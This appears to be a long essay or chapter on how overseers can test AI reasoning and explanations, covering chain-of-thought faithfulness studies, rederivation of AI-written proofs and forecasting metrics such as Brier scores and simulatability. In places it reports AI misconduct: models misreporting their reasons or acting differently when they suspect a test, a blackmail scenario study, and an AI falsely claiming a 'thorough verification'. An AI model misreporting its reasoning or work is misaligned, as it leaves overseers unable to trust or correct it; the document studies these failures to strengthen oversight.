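An overseer who follows a chain of thought forms a picture of which step led to which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether that picture matches what the model does. The researchers used 30 reasoning texts in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 grade-school mathematics problems. For each sentence they examined, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the examined sentence with the rest of the preceding text intact. If the new version had a different meaning, the original sentence depended on the deleted one. Another AI rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only clear-cut cases.

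They turned the results into 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when removed. As a clue, it also showed how the target would begin without that sentence. The 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language, and the higher-scoring half earned a bonus.

Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific or technical background, more education, frequent use of AI and familiarity with reasoning texts made no significant difference. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer did no better.

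Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the right sentence. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right 40% of the time. With only 25 questions, the true figure could be from about 21% to 61%. Participants did better with texts by DeepSeek-R1 (37.8% correct) than with those by Qwen3-32B (20.9%). The Qwen figure is below chance, so something in those texts drew people towards the wrong sentences.

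### Whether deletion is a fair measure

One question shows what may have drawn people to a wrong answer. The model is solving a problem about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably expect it to depend on an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began instead with "So first, maybe I should find".

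The restated problem is an obvious source for the 60 metres, but deleting it changes little because the figure is also in the question. Deletion therefore tests whether the model needs a sentence, and a model may use a sentence it doesn't need. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same difficulty with whole answers, since models can often recover the correct answer from other steps when an important one is missing.

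Deleting a phrase can also overstate how much the text after it depends on it. Without "let me break this down", the model wrote a different next sentence, but it may still have reached the 60 metres one line later. Levy and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next word, which rules out random variation between runs but means that a tiny shift in probability can produce a completely different sentence.

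A model may also respond differently to edited text than to text it generated itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines scenarios in which a model decides whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other texts had almost no effect on the decision, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements that the model generated at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. A test that inserts text from outside the model may therefore make a step look unimportant when it mattered.

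Still, other measures also show a mismatch between the text and how the model uses it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports on a method that hides an earlier step from the model and calculates how much the word probabilities in a later step change. The resulting links between steps did not match those the wording suggests. The AI judges in the study by Du and colleagues also had trouble, although that study deleted nothing.

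Levy and colleagues give good reason to doubt that readers can tell which sentence prompted the next one. They did not test whether readers can judge if an argument is valid or identify what the final answer depended on. The problems were also so easy that the models solved all of them, and Lanham and colleagues' results suggest that models rely least on the text when questions are easy. Readers might do better with hard problems, where the model needs its intermediate results.

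### When faithfulness matters

Neither test shows whether a proposal is sound, because a faithful explanation can be wrong and an unfaithful one can be right, as the bus plan illustrated. The altered Huhulian chain shows exactly why the AI missed the correct answer, while an AI that took an answer from a stolen key could still write a valid proof of it. How the AI reached its answer matters less if the overseer can check the argument itself, as a mathematician can check a proof line by line.

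Faithfulness matters most when the endorsement depends on something the argument can't show, such as the AI's goal or what it will do next. A misreported reason is therefore dangerous when the endorsement serves as a training reward, and it would be just as dangerous if the city let the AI adjust routes every week without approval. The AI's reasons also matter for a single plan if the planner can check only part of it, because an AI that tailored the plan to the planner's preferences may have left out facts that count against the plan.

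The hint test is more practical for an office that uses a commercial AI service, because it only requires running the request again. The step-removal test requires seeing and editing the full chain of thought, which is why Levy and colleagues used open models and could not test Claude or ChatGPT. The hint should look like it belongs in the request, because a model that suspects a test may report its reasons more fully than it does in ordinary work. When the hint was a plain summary in the user's message, Gema and colleagues' AI judge found signs in 14% of Kimi K2.6's transcripts that the model suspected a test.

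## Rederivation: rebuilding the argument without the explanation

Suppose a faithfulness check shows that the AI really chose the bus plan because it estimated each wait as half the time between buses. The planner still doesn't know whether waits will fall. *Rederivation*, or rebuilding the argument without looking at the explanation, tests the argument itself. The rebuilder has to supply each step and give a reason for it, so they can get stuck at a gap in the argument that a reader would easily miss.

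### What people miss when they read

People tend to overrate how well they could do this. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked graduate students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, the students rated their understanding lower. Their ratings rose again after they read an expert's description. Rozenblit and Keil call this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker or absent for film plots and for procedures such as baking cookies, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it.

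This is a good reason to have overseers write out an argument before they say how sure they are of it. But it doesn't show that rebuilding an argument exposes false explanations, because the students only rated themselves and the expert descriptions were correct.

Studies of how people read mathematical proofs come closer, since some of the proofs are wrong. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four attempts by other students to prove that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. Only one attempt was valid. Just under half of the undergraduates' first verdicts were right, about what guessing would give. By the end of an interview in which they reread the attempts and answered questions about them, 81% of their verdicts were right. The undergraduates described careful reading habits, but those descriptions did not reliably indicate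 how well they judged the proofs.

In *Proof Validation in Real Analysis*, Alcock and Weber (2005) showed 13 undergraduates an argument that √*n* grows without limit because each root is larger than the one before. The conclusion is true, but the argument doesn't prove it, because a sequence can keep rising and still approach a finite limit. Only two students rejected the argument because of this gap. Most of the others saw the problem once the interviewer asked whether the last line followed from the rest, so they had the knowledge to find it but had not used it.

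Experts do better, but they don't always agree on what counts as a proof. Inglis and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians about a short calculus argument. About a quarter judged it valid and the rest invalid. Two competent overseers can therefore read the same explanation, notice the same things and still disagree about whether to approve it.

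### How to run a rederivation

1. Write down the claim to establish, the material the rebuilder may use, and the results they may cite without deriving them.
2. Have the rebuilder work in writing, with the explanation out of reach. For each step, they note whether it comes from a record, a derivation, a cited result or an assumption.
3. Compare the rebuilt argument with the explanation, and settle each difference by going back to the source material.
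4. Change one premise at a time and ask the rebuilder which steps fail. Include a change that should make no difference, to catch people who say that everything fails.

An overseer can attempt the problem before reading the explanation or rebuild the argument afterwards. Attempting it first is stricter, because the overseer can't copy an argument they haven't seen. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides some evidence for this approach. It tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. The 199 participants chose substitutes for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Others had to wait for the advice or click to request it.

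Taken together, these three designs made people follow wrong advice less often than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate the problem. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants committed only to an answer, not to an argument, so the experiment supports the timing more than the rebuilding itself.

The planner can't design their own bus network before reading the AI's, but they can estimate the average wait on one trunk line after the change, write the figure down and then see how the AI got three minutes. Rebuilding the argument after reading it is more practical when the overseer could never have found it alone, but they could then just repeat it from memory.

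It also matters who rebuilds the argument. A colleague who has never seen the explanation can't recite it. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a proving system with a similar separation. The AI that checks a proof sees the proof and its references, but not how the proving AI arrived at it, because authors tend to believe their own proofs "and so do models". A colleague's success shows that the argument can be rebuilt, but not that the overseer understands it. An overseer who will have to adjust the plan when conditions change should rebuild at least part of the argument themselves.

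The person rebuilding the argument can start from the goal alone or from an outline of the explanation's main steps. If they start from the goal alone, they may find a different argument, which supports the conclusion without testing the explanation. With an outline, they follow the explanation's argument and finish sooner, but they don't have to work out which steps it needs. If the AI's outline goes from gaps to waits to trip times, nothing in it prompts the planner to ask who stops travelling.

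### Scoring a rebuilt argument

Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment Model for Proof Comprehension in Undergraduate Mathematics*, list seven kinds of question that show how well someone has understood a proof. Three concern individual statements and four concern the proof as a whole. They carry over to the bus plan:

| What the question tests | Question for the planner |
|---|---|
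| Meaning of terms and statements | Whose waits does the "average wait" include? |
| Status of each statement | Is "riders wait half the gap" a measurement, an assumption or a result? |
| Justification of claims | Why would a six-minute gap give a three-minute wait? |
| Summary of the main idea | Where do the four minutes saved come from? |
| Division into parts | Which part of the saving would remain without the timed connections? |
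| Transfer to another setting | How would the same argument go for a ferry? |
| Illustration by example | What is the average wait if the gaps alternate between one minute and eleven? |

Mejia-Ramos and colleagues designed their questions for proofs that are correct. A planner could answer the first six well and still believe a false rule. The last question exposes the error only because the example has uneven gaps. An example with two equal gaps would seem to confirm the rule.

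An auditor should therefore also record what supports each step. A step counts as rebuilt if the rebuilder derived it or found it in the records. If they cited or assumed it, the step stays open until someone checks it. The argument passes when no step the conclusion depends on is still open.

A rebuilt argument that differs from the explanation is not necessarily worse. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with human ones and flagged 29 as wrong. Two experts cleared three of these. The judge had marked a case as missing because the human proof covered it, although the proposition didn't ask for it. For the other 26, an AI tried again with the proposition, the results it could cite and a note on the error to avoid, but without the human proof. This retry is a useful model for step 1 of the procedure.

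Failing to rebuild an argument is usually weaker evidence than succeeding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of proposals are sound, and that an office rebuilds the arguments for 60% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 90% to 98%. A failure has a ratio of 40/90, or 0.44, and lowers the chance only to 80%.

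Liu reports a case in which most attempts to rederive a true result failed. Ronnie Cheng had finished a paper about matroids, which are structures that generalize linear independence. Cheng delayed posting it so that Liu's group could see whether AI systems would prove the main results without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro failed, and so did a system with one AI prover and one checker. A larger team of AI agents succeeded in about five days.

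None of these studies measured how often people can rebuild the argument for an unsound proposal. An office can measure this by seeding errors, as described earlier, and having people rebuild the arguments instead of reading them.

### The bus plan with one false step

Suppose that the AI's argument for cutting the average wait from six minutes to three is right except for the half-the-gap rule.

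A planner who has to derive that rule would begin with a single gap. If riders arrive at a steady rate, a gap of *h* minutes collects a number of riders proportional to *h*, and they wait *h*/2 minutes on average. The waiting time built up in that gap is therefore proportional to *h*²/2. Adding up all the gaps and dividing by the number of riders gives:

average wait = (*h*₁² + *h*₂² + … + *h*ₖ²) / (2 × (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₖ))

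If every gap is six minutes, this comes to three minutes. For the earlier example of alternating gaps, it gives 122/24, or about 5.1 minutes. The planner can't get from the formula to "half the gap" without assuming that all gaps are equal, which the explanation never mentions. Whether the planner gets this far depends on how they set up the task:

| The planner starts from | They may take as given | Wait they calculate | Does the false step show? |
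|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's outline | The half-the-gap rule | 3 minutes | No |
| The goal | The same rule, cited from a handbook | 3 minutes | No |
| The goal | Only that riders arrive steadily | 3 minutes if the gaps are equal | Yes, as an unchecked condition |
| The goal and arrival records from a line with bunching | The recorded gaps | 5.1 minutes | Yes, as a different number |

The planner can use the third row to identify which records to look up, though the row doesn't show that the plan fails. Applying the same formula to today's service would also show whether riders now wait six minutes, as the AI assumes.

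A planner who cited the rule can still show understanding by working out what happens when the premises change. The rule fails if the gaps between buses become uneven, and today's six-minute figure is wrong if riders check the timetable before they leave home. If those riders now wait only four minutes, cutting the wait to three would save them one minute instead of three. Switching to electric buses that run to the same timetable wouldn't affect the reasoning about waiting. A planner who can't say which of these changes matters has probably memorized the argument.

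If the task is to show that the average recorded trip falls to 34 minutes, rebuilding the argument would not reveal the riders who may stop taking the bus, because that claim could be true and a perfect rebuild would confirm it. The planner has to set a different claim in step 1, such as that today's travellers will spend less time travelling.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

Mathematicians faced the overseer's problem on a large scale in 2026. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results by an unreleased model, each with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Liu writes that about half of these were unverified at release.

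Readers can't easily judge AI-written proofs by their general impression. Klowden and Tao (2026) explain in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that mathematicians often judge an argument partly by its "smell", meaning signs of quality they notice before checking any step. They add that people don't always check long papers line by line, and that AI-written mathematics can look flawless while containing basic mistakes.

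Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten August results and found no confirmed substantive error surviving in a principal result. They treat confidence as cumulative, and they count human reconstruction and formal checking as separate layers because a person still has to establish that the computer-checked statement means what the paper claims.

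The reviewers did only part of that reconstruction. One recalculated a central constant in the first result, ½ log₂(2π/*e*), or about 0.6044, but didn't rederive all the estimates that lead to it. Another found no error in the eighth result's proof but asked for a major revision because several steps were too compressed to check fully. Sienicki and Sienicki record that case as "verification incomplete", a category an office could use for plans that nobody has managed to rebuild.

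Other mathematicians sometimes in effect rederived a result from the goal alone. One of the August results disproves a conjecture by Alain Connes with an infinite family of counterexamples. S. Zhou, working independently of OpenAI but with help from one of its models, found a single pair of counterexamples. The conjecture would therefore be false even if OpenAI's proof had a flaw, but Zhou's work doesn't confirm the infinite family.

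One objection in the audit was the reviewer's mistake. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was valid only for the altered formula. Step 3 of the procedure is therefore to check the source before concluding that either argument is wrong.

### The errors reported in November

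The results in Liu's November notes seem much worse. OSVerify, a checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed.

The two verdicts apply to different papers and rest on different standards. Liu cites the October collection as the source of the eleven papers, and one of their subjects, Kakeya sets in four dimensions, is not among the ten August results. Sienicki and Sienicki looked for errors that would undermine a principal result, while Liu counts mistakes in the proofs and reports that the main conclusions survived revision. A paper could therefore have a nontrivial mistake in its proof and still pass the August standard.

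A mistake in every paper would not be unusual for human authors either. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published AI research, and the checker flagged an average of 5.9 objective mistakes per paper at one leading conference in 2025. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they reviewed. Also, eleven papers on prominent problems don't show how common mistakes are among all 722 manuscripts.

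Some errors do invalidate a result. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

Both verdicts come from people with a stake in the result. Sienicki and Sienicki helped to write the reviews they assess, and Liu helped to develop OSVerify. Liu's finding that mistakes exist is hard to dispute because the experts confirmed it, while a failure to find errors depends more on how hard people looked.

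Liu's clearest case of repeated reviews missing an error is *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026), which proved, with AI assistance, a conjecture about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Anthropic and OpenAI models found nothing wrong with an early draft. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places and suggested corrections. Human reviewers had also missed the error, according to Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*.

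OSVerify checks proofs without rebuilding them. It divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts, asks a model to propose errors in each, and has a validator check every proposed error separately. Nie and colleagues reason that checking a proposed error is easier than searching a whole proof for one. Alcock and Weber's students also found checking easier when the interviewer pointed to the last line.

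In a test on research-level problems with a fairly weak model, Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with 16 separate verdicts on each whole solution. With both methods set to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions, the repeated verdicts accepted 64% of the invalid ones and OSVerify accepted 42%. Acceptance by OSVerify therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, compared with about 1.5 for the repeated verdicts. These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the test problems themselves.

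The work on the Manin constant also included some rederivation. Chi and colleagues rule out one remaining case, in which the constant would be 2, by two different arguments, so an error in one would not by itself undermine the conclusion. When Nie and colleagues combined OSVerify with a problem-solving system, the combined system reproduced the result without step-by-step guidance from experts.

### Reciting instead of rebuilding

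An overseer with a good memory can write out the explanation an hour later and appear to have rebuilt it. The auditor should be suspicious if the steps come in the same order with the same examples, or if the overseer can't say what a changed premise would affect. Waiting a few days before the test makes recall harder, and changing the numbers makes a remembered answer wrong.

An AI system asked to rebuild an argument can also recite it instead of deriving it. Bui-Thanh (2026), in *The AI Research Assistant*, noticed that two AI systems proved the same result in the same notation, and suggests that they had learned from similar data. Cheng's delay in posting the matroid paper guarded against one form of recitation, because the systems could not look up the proof.

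### Rebuilding the same mistake

Some false steps are so natural that the rebuilder makes them too. A student who accepts that a rising sequence must grow without limit would probably use that claim in their own proof. Using half the gap is equally tempting for anyone who learned the rule at work. If the office in the earlier example shares the false belief behind 30% of unsound proposals, it will tend to rebuild those too. If it also rebuilds 60% of sound proposals, the likelihood ratio is then at most 60/30, or 2.

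Having more people or AI agents rebuild the argument helps little if they all learned the same rule. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) describes developing a proof with several AI agents and treating their agreement as a reason for further checking, not as proof. Counterexamples found during the search had already refuted some overly strong claims.

Trying a doubtful step on a specific case can expose a mistake that everyone shares. Bui-Thanh asked an AI to check a general formula that two students had conjectured. The AI tried *n* = 3 and found that the formula failed. The same AI then announced a "thorough verification" of a corrected formula, which was also wrong because it lacked some factorials. A second AI, asked the same question, gave the correct formula. Comparing the two answers would have revealed the error even to someone who could derive neither.

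Checking a single case can also mislead. *A note on a recent claimed proof* (2026) examines a claimed proof that Catalan's constant, about 0.916, is irrational. The claimed proof gives one coefficient as −0.00966. When others recomputed it, they got −0.02 at the smallest size they tried but between 0.45 and 0.94 at larger sizes. Someone who had stopped at the smallest size would have found the expected negative sign. The recomputation's code cut off a series too early, but this did not change the sign at the larger sizes.

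### Arguments too long to rebuild

Kontorovich (*The Shape of Math To Come*, 2025) calculates that an AI that gets 99% of steps right, with independent errors, would complete a 1,000-step argument correctly about 0.004% of the time. So long arguments most need checking, but they are also the hardest to rebuild. The AI agents' proof of Cheng's results rests on 499 separately checked facts. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 has about 17 million lines, far more than any person could rebuild.

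If one of 499 steps is false, an overseer who rebuilds 50 at random has about a 10% chance of picking it. It is better to choose the steps that most of the argument depends on, as Chi and colleagues did with their two arguments for one case, or to recompute a central number, as the reviewer of OpenAI's first result did. For the bus plan, the central number is the average wait.

An overseer can also rebuild the overall strategy without the details. Klowden and Tao argue that local errors are more likely to be repairable when a proof has a clear strategy for its main difficulties. The eleven corrected preprints fit this view, but the three withdrawn manuscripts show that some local errors are fatal. Understanding the strategy is therefore better evidence that some version of the argument will work than that this version is correct.

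Kontorovich also imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician would have to check all of them before building on any, so Kontorovich asks, "why not just work out the mathematics myself?" An office that insisted on rebuilding every step would face the same question. It would also have to turn down plans whose arguments its staff could not rebuild.

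## Prediction: forecasting cases the explanation did not cover

An overseer who could never rebuild the AI's argument can still show that they learned something from the explanation by forecasting a case it didn't cover. Forecasting can also expose a mistake the overseer shares with the AI, such as the half-the-gap rule. Rebuilding the argument may not reveal such a mistake.

The planner can forecast the AI's decisions or the plan's results. To test forecasts of decisions, someone gives the AI slightly different data, and the planner predicts which routes it will withdraw. To test forecasts of results, the planner predicts how long riders will wait once the new network is running. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. If the AI faithfully explains that it calculates each wait as half the time between vehicles, the planner may forecast its next ten plans correctly and still get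 every wait wrong.

### How to run the test

The steps are much the same for both kinds of forecast:

1. Choose the cases, and define what counts as each outcome, before the forecaster sees the explanation. Someone other than the forecaster should do this.
2. Tell the forecaster what the AI proposes, but not why, and ask for the probability of each outcome.
3. Show the explanation and ask for the probabilities again.
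4. Find out what happens. For forecasts about the AI, run it on each case several times, because its answers vary. For forecasts about a plan, wait for the results or use past cases whose results the forecaster doesn't know.
5. Score both sets of forecasts and compare them.

The most useful cases are those where the stated reason and a rival reason lead to different outcomes. The AI describes the nine routes it would withdraw as lightly used. An auditor could edit the data so that one of these routes carries the same number of people, but only on short trips. A planner who accepts the stated reason will expect the AI to withdraw the route anyway. If the AI actually picked routes because they add long trips to the average, it will probably keep this one.

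A second look at a case can improve a forecast even if the explanation is useless. To allow for this, the auditor can have another group forecast twice without seeing the explanation.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Counting right and wrong forecasts treats a hesitant 55% and a confident 99% alike. The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes confidence into account:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

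Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If they believe the probability is *q* and state *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. The absolute difference between *p* and the outcome *o* is not proper. Under that rule, the same person would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so they could improve their expected score by exaggerating.

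### Generality and precision

*Simulatability* is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea to free-form explanations, using changed questions to test the predictions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. This explanation is sensible, but it would lead a reader to predict the same answer about pork belly, and GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

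The researchers had AI models write new questions to fit each explanation. They then kept the questions to which, in people's judgment, the explanation implied an answer. Two measures follow:

- *simulation precision* = questions where the implied answer matches the model's actual answer ÷ all questions with an implied answer
- *simulation generality* = 1 − the average similarity between two questions with an implied answer

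An explanation is general if it lets the reader forecast answers to very different questions, and precise if those forecasts are right. The two measures did not correlate.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Training a model on approval therefore can't be relied on to make its behaviour easier to forecast.

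Precision leaves out every question to which the explanation implies no answer. On this task, that was about 41% of the questions, even though AI models had written the questions to fit the explanations. An overseer may care most about the questions left out. For example, the bus plan's explanation implies nothing about how many riders will give up, so a question about that would not lower its precision. An auditor should report how many questions were left out, along with precision on the rest.

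Forecasts of plans and other long outputs are harder to score, because nobody can predict the exact wording. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into separate points and measured precision, the share of those points that appeared in the output for a new input. For GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since the AI that split the explanations did so correctly 96% of the time for news and 57% for medicine. A planner could use the same approach to forecast features of the AI's next plan, such as whether it times connections or cuts routes at the edge of the city.

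### How much the explanation adds

A precision of 80% means little if people could have forecast 80% of the answers without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare forecasts made with and without it. Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

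A value of 1 means the explanation makes every forecast right, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it misleads.

Suppose the planner forecasts what the AI will do in 40 cases. They get 24 right (60%) without the explanation and 30 right (75%) with it. Their errors fall from 16 to 10, so the normalized gain is 6/16, or 37.5%.

The result is less certain than it looks, and the uncertainty depends on how many forecasts changed. If the planner changed nine forecasts from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, a 95% interval for the normalized gain runs from about −7% to 63%, so the explanation may not have helped. If they changed six from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, the interval runs from about 9% to 57%. With the first pattern of changes, narrowing the interval to 26%–47% would take about 400 cases. The auditor should therefore record each forecast before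 and after the explanation, not just the two totals.

### Four studies with different answers

Mayne and colleagues report the most favourable result. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Five other AI models then forecast each model's answer for a similar person who differed in at most two respects, such as age and type of chest pain. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations improved the accuracy of these forecasts for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%).

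The normalized gain varied widely between topics. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. For the models examined in detail, all five forecasters were wrong on between 6% and 15% of explanations.

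People gained much less in an earlier study. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to forecast GPT-4's answers to variations of yes-or-no questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of about 5%. With so few people, the true effect could well be zero. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

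The volunteers picked the right answer slightly more often, but their forecasts could still have become worse because their confidence rose more than their accuracy. If the two confidence ratings correspond to stated probabilities of 65% and 85%, the average Brier score would rise from about 0.24 to 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50%.

The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can help or hurt their forecasts. Volunteers did well when the new question depended on a criterion the explanation stated, such as whether a programme provides free school lunches. But one volunteer who had read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs concluded that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger. That comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer, and in such cases people sometimes abandoned a correct forecast.

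*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) found that the type of explanation affects how well a judge can forecast a model's answers. Three small open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An AI judge then forecast each model's exact answer to a second question about the same passage. The table gives the average gain across the three models.

| What the judge saw about the first answer | Gain in exact forecasts |
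|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 21.5 points |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 13.8 points |
| The model's post-hoc explanation | 3.5 points |
| A fluent rewriting of the most influential evidence | 2.1 points |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −0.3 points |

The researchers identified influential sentences and words by changing parts of the passage and observing how the answer changed. A plain statement that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence helped the judge far more than a fluent rewriting of such evidence, which helped little even though readers may prefer it.

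The August study, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), is the least encouraging. The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a function returns in 26 of 30 runs. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 runs.

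The researchers then tested whether a model's own explanation helps another AI forecast the effect of such edits. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B gave no benefit before the models were trained on tens of thousands of explanations from these investigations. After training, their explanations helped weak forecasters but made strong ones, which already did well from the conversation alone, less accurate. The trained models confidently described specific edits that they said would change their behaviour, but they were often wrong, and strong forecasters who followed them made more mistakes.

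### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of cases tested. A patient's record lists a limited number of attributes, so an explanation that names the important ones covers many of the possible changes. A long conversation contains many more possible causes, and the explanation may not mention the one the auditor edits. Karvonen and colleagues also chose unexpected behaviour, and the false claims about causes in their study were ones an investigator had thought worth testing. They suggest that the choice of tasks may explain their disagreement with Mayne and colleagues.

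How much an explanation helps also depends on the forecaster's ability. In the January study, explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger judge's by about 15. Karvonen and colleagues also found that stronger forecasters gained less, and their strongest forecasters got worse. Mayne and colleagues did not use the most capable forecasters available, so stronger ones might have gained less from the same explanations.

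AI judges also make poor substitutes for people here. On the questions the volunteers answered, an AI judge agreed with their forecasts only about 60% of the time. Hong and Roth also measured how often the AI judges guessed, so part of the judges' large gain may come from guessing more often rather than more accurately. The older study by Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on the narrower question of what the explanation logically implies. An office that wants to know whether its planners can forecast the AI's behavior should test the planners rather than rely on an AI judge.

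Training explains why the explanations did harm in the August study, but not why they failed to help, because the untrained models' explanations didn't help either. The trained models learned to write reports that list causes and supporting experiments, but they may have learned the form of those reports faster than they learned to identify the causes of their own behavior. Such an explanation is worse for an overseer than a vague one, because people are more likely to make a confident forecast from a detailed explanation.

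The June results are harder to interpret. The advantage of chains of thought over post-hoc explanations appears in neither Chen and colleagues' study nor the January study. In the June study, the second question concerned the same passage as the first, so a chain of thought could nearly state the answer. In one printed example, the question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine opened, and the chain of thought already states that the passage doesn't mention such an office. That helps the judge forecast the answer, but the explanation arguably covered the case.

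### Whether the gain comes from the AI's own reasons

An explanation can improve forecasts without reporting why the AI gave its answer. A planner who reads any competent account of bus networks may get better at forecasting what a competent AI will propose.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanation and 31.7% with a substitute. The differences ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the researchers take them as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders can't see. Similarly, in the June study, one model's chain of thought also helped the judge predict other models' answers, though less than it helped with that model's own.

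Karvonen and colleagues tested for such self-knowledge by training one model to forecast its own reactions to edits and a second model to forecast the first one's, using the same data. The second model did just as well. They also gave forecasters three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved the forecasts. These findings don't strictly conflict with the earlier result, which concerns explanations rather than trained forecasts, but together they leave little reason to treat a large gain as proof of faithfulness.

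As a control, an office's auditor can ask a different AI to justify the same bus plan, give that justification to some forecasters and the original explanation to others, and compare how much each group's forecasts improve. If both groups improve equally, the forecasters learned about bus networks from the original explanation, but apparently nothing specific to the AI that chose the plan.

### Forecasting what a plan will bring about

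There is little evidence on this second kind of forecast. The obvious experiment is to have people forecast a plan's results with and without its explanation, then carry out the plan and score the forecasts, but the closest studies measure something else.

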